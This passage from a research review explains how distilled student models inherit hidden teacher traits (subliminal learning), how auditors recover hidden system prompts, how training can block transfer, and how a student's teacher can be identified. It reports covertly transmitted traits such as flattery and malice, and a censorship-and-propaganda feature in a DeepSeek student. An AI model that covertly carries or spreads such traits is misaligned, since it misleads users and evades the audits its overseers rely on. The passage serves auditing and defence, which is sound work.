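They tested this with ten tasks, including listing numbers, colours or minerals, reasoning, and summarising news. For each task, they estimated the trait's direction from the other nine and removed it from the student's weight change. This suppressed the animal preference without harming performance on the tasks they measured. When they pushed the weights several times further along the same line, the student mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions such as "What is the capital of France?" It also mentioned the animal when asked for its least favourite, so the method seems to reveal the subject of a trait more clearly than the attitude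 towards it.

The calculation always returns a direction, whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait. If the teacher formatted all its answers the same way, that habit could be the most consistent change and hide a weaker trait. Egan and colleagues used only one Qwen model and gave the teacher the same system prompt for every task. They did not test traits that appear only under certain conditions, and such traits would break the assumption that the trait is consistent.

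The method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* searches the training data instead of the student's weights and produces a description in words. Suppose the teacher wrote each answer y to a request x under a hidden system prompt. A researcher can look for the prompt s that minimises

average of −log P(y | x, s),

where P is the original model's probability. With unlimited, unfiltered data, no other prompt can score lower than the true one, because the excess is a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

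Searching all possible sentences is impractical, so the method first finds a "soft prompt", a sequence of vectors that need not correspond to any words. It then has the model state its system prompt, generates many possible sentences, and keeps those that best predict the data. On number lists from teachers that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 recovered prompts contained the animal's name. Seven methods that did not put a soft prompt into words never recovered the animal's name.

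The method also worked on preference data that researchers had selected to convey flattery or malice. For almost every student model tested, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which a language model could guess the trait. Runs on randomly selected data almost never did. But some recovered prompts included invented details, such as one that described a flattering assistant as "very judgmental about carbs". An auditor should therefore treat a recovered prompt as a hypothesis and test whether the student behaves as it describes.

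### Training that blocks hidden traits

A developer can try to prevent subliminal transfer without knowing the trait. Yanagisawa and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training objective:

loss on the teacher's answers + λ·KL(base model ‖ student).

The penalty discourages the student from moving away from its base model's predictions. Its weight, λ, stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. Across five models, ordinary training on number lists raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points with the penalty. When the students trained on mathematical reasoning, the penalty reduced this rise from 3.32 points to 0.85. It also reduced their average improvement in mathematics from 23.0 points to 22.2, though one Llama model lost more than 7 points of its improvement. Applying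 the penalty late in training worked less well, presumably because the student had already picked up the trait.

The number of different examples also affects what a student inherits. Prasanna and colleagues trained a Llama student on chat and mathematics answers from a more capable Qwen model that had a favourite animal. Repeating 1,000 answers sixteen times, instead of using 16,000 answers once, reduced the student's preference for that animal from 34% to 2% without harming its mathematics. But Tiapkin and colleagues found that repeated passes over a fixed set of answers can cause teacher hacking. A developer who repeats answers to stop a student inheriting a preference should therefore check that the student isn't copying more of its teacher's errors.

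### Identifying the teacher

To trace a feature to a teacher, an auditor needs to know which model the teacher was. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* that this is hard to determine from the student alone. Some models' writing is easy for any model to predict, so the model whose writing the student predicts best may not be its teacher. They therefore compare the student with an earlier checkpoint from the same family and measure how much its predictions of each model's writing have improved. The invented losses below illustrate why the comparison matters (lower is better).

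| | Loss on teacher A's text | Loss on teacher B's text |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.62 | 1.20 |
| Student | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Improvement | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The student predicts A's text better, but its improvement points to B.

Researchers trained 19 students on answers from three teachers and then tried to pick each student's teacher from four candidates. Using the student's loss alone, they identified the teacher in 29% of cases when it was a Llama model and in none when it was one of the other two. When they instead measured how much the loss had improved over the earlier checkpoint, they identified all 19 correctly. This method also picked out R1 from ten candidates for seven publicly released students, although the researchers didn't know the exact prompts used to train DeepSeek's own students. In one series of tests, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

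The method needs the teacher's written reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, they failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any student. The method is also less reliable when the true teacher may not be among the candidates, because the auditor must then decide how large an improvement counts as distillation. With a threshold set on known teachers, the method was right in 83% of cases for new students of those teachers, but in only 61% for students of a new teacher.

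A test of Alibaba's QwQ-32B pointed to R1 as a possible teacher, though the result was reported as preliminary. Olmo 3's developers used answers from both models. If R1 did teach QwQ-32B, a feature supported by both sets of answers may have only one source.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, take a different approach, which resembles the control missing from most studies of students' internals. They trained 50 copies of a Llama model on a Qwen teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same questions. They then measured whether a suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning more like the first group or the second. The probability of a false accusation is estimated by

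p = (1 + number of independent models that match the teacher at least as well as the suspect) / 51.

The smallest possible value is about 0.02. The test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent model. But the independent models learned only from reference answers, so the test may partly detect training on any written reasoning. A third group trained on another model's reasoning would show whether the test detects this teacher in particular. The auditor also needs questions from the suspect's training data and must know how its developer trained it.

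*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how to detect distillation from the student's weights and the teacher's public interface, without the training data. A teacher's owner can also watermark the model's output in advance with a statistical pattern in its choice of words. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) builds on evidence that watermarked text leaves a detectable signature in students trained on it. Rawat and colleagues point out that later training can weaken or remove this signature. Even identifying the teacher with certainty shows only that the student learned from it, so the auditor still has to test each feature separately.

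### What developers would have to record

Developers often don't document how their models are related. *LLM DNA* tries to reconstruct these relationships for 305 language models by comparing their answers to 600 benchmark questions and arranging the models in a family tree. The tree can suggest which relationships to investigate, but two models may give similar answers because one taught the other, because they had the same teacher, or because they read the same text.

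Better records would make much of this investigation unnecessary. A developer would need to keep the exact starting checkpoint and some intermediate ones, because computing activation differences and searching for a teacher both depend on an earlier version of the model. For every training answer, the developer should also record which model and version wrote it, along with the system prompt and sampling settings used.

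The developer should also keep the filtering rules and the rejected answers. Without them, an auditor can't distinguish a tendency of the teacher from one introduced by the filter. If a model scored or selected the examples, the record should name that model too, since selection alone can transmit a trait. The record should also include the training settings, including the form of the labels, the number of passes and whether the developer updated all the weights. The developer should set aside some real answers or measurements that neither the teacher nor the student has seen.

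### Five tests of a feature

With these records, an auditor could run the tests below. In each of the first three, the auditor trains a second student with one thing changed and looks for the feature again.

| Test | If the feature is still there or passes | If it disappears or fails | What could mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on real answers to the same prompts | The student didn't need this teacher to acquire it | The teacher's answers probably supplied it | Real answers may differ in length and style, or may include text by other models |
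| Swap the teacher | It isn't specific to the first teacher | It depends on the first teacher's answers | Both teachers may have the same blind spot, or the new answers may suppress a feature that has another source |
| Change the student's starting weights | It doesn't depend on the original weights | The original weights supplied it or helped the teacher transmit it | The new student may be less capable, or its pretraining text may have contained the same feature |
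| Compare it with fresh observations | It describes the world accurately under the conditions tested | The teacher or the student has introduced an error | The measurements may be wrong, or may cover only familiar conditions |
| Intervene on the feature | The student uses it | The student may not use it, or may have a backup | Steering with a meaningless direction can also change outputs, and later layers may correct the change |

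One test can sometimes correct a misreading of another. A feature that disappears when the student has different starting weights may still come from the teacher, since subliminal traits usually disappear then too. Swapping the teacher while keeping the original starting weights would reveal the teacher's role. Fresh observations are the only test in the table that compares a feature directly with the world, though they can't settle where it came from. To test a claim about causes, the observations should include cases in which one influence changes while the others stay fixed, as in the carbon dioxide experiment.

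The auditor also needs a way to recognise the same feature in a second student. Training can rotate a model's activations, so a probe fitted to the first student may fail on the second even if the second student has the feature. A crosscoder trained on both students can help, but the auditor should train it several times. The auditor should train several students of each kind with different random seeds, to measure how much the feature varies by chance.

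### One feature through the tests

Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a party-alignment feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a student that DeepSeek made by training the pretrained version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on the reasoning of an updated R1. In intervention tests, amplifying the feature produced propaganda and suppressing it removed censorship, so the feature affects the student's output. This is useful to someone deciding whether to deploy the student, wherever the feature came from.

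Either the starting weights or the teacher could have supplied the feature. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B began as the same pretrained model and has a similar feature, but the researchers found the two features with separate crosscoders, so they may not be the same direction. In the open replication of Google DeepMind's work, another pretrained Qwen model gave many censored answers before any distillation. There is also evidence for the teacher, since Anthropic mentions earlier findings that DeepSeek's R1-70B refuses questions on topics sensitive to the party. DeepSeek built its R1 student of that size on a Llama model, so R1's answers can probably produce the behaviour without Qwen's weights.

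If either source alone can produce the feature, removing only one would leave the feature in place, which could wrongly suggest that the removed source plays no part. The auditor should therefore vary both at once.

| Starting model | Trained on R1's answers | Trained on an uncensored teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, pretrained | The existing student has the feature | If it appears, R1 wasn't necessary |
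| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | If it appears, Qwen's weights weren't necessary | If it appears, the prompts or ordinary pretraining text may be enough |

All four students should train on the same prompts, with no questions about China. The uncensored teacher's answers to such questions might overwrite a feature that came from Qwen's weights, much as a few honest answers outweighed the censorship in the open replication. A fifth student, trained from Qwen's weights on answers written by people, would show whether the feature can appear without a teacher model.

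To compare the feature with the world, the auditor has to decide what the feature is supposed to describe. Historical records would show that the statements it promotes about Tiananmen Square are false, but it might still accurately indicate which subjects the Chinese government censors. The auditor could test that by checking whether the feature activates on topics from published lists of censored terms and stays inactive on equally controversial topics that the government does not censor.
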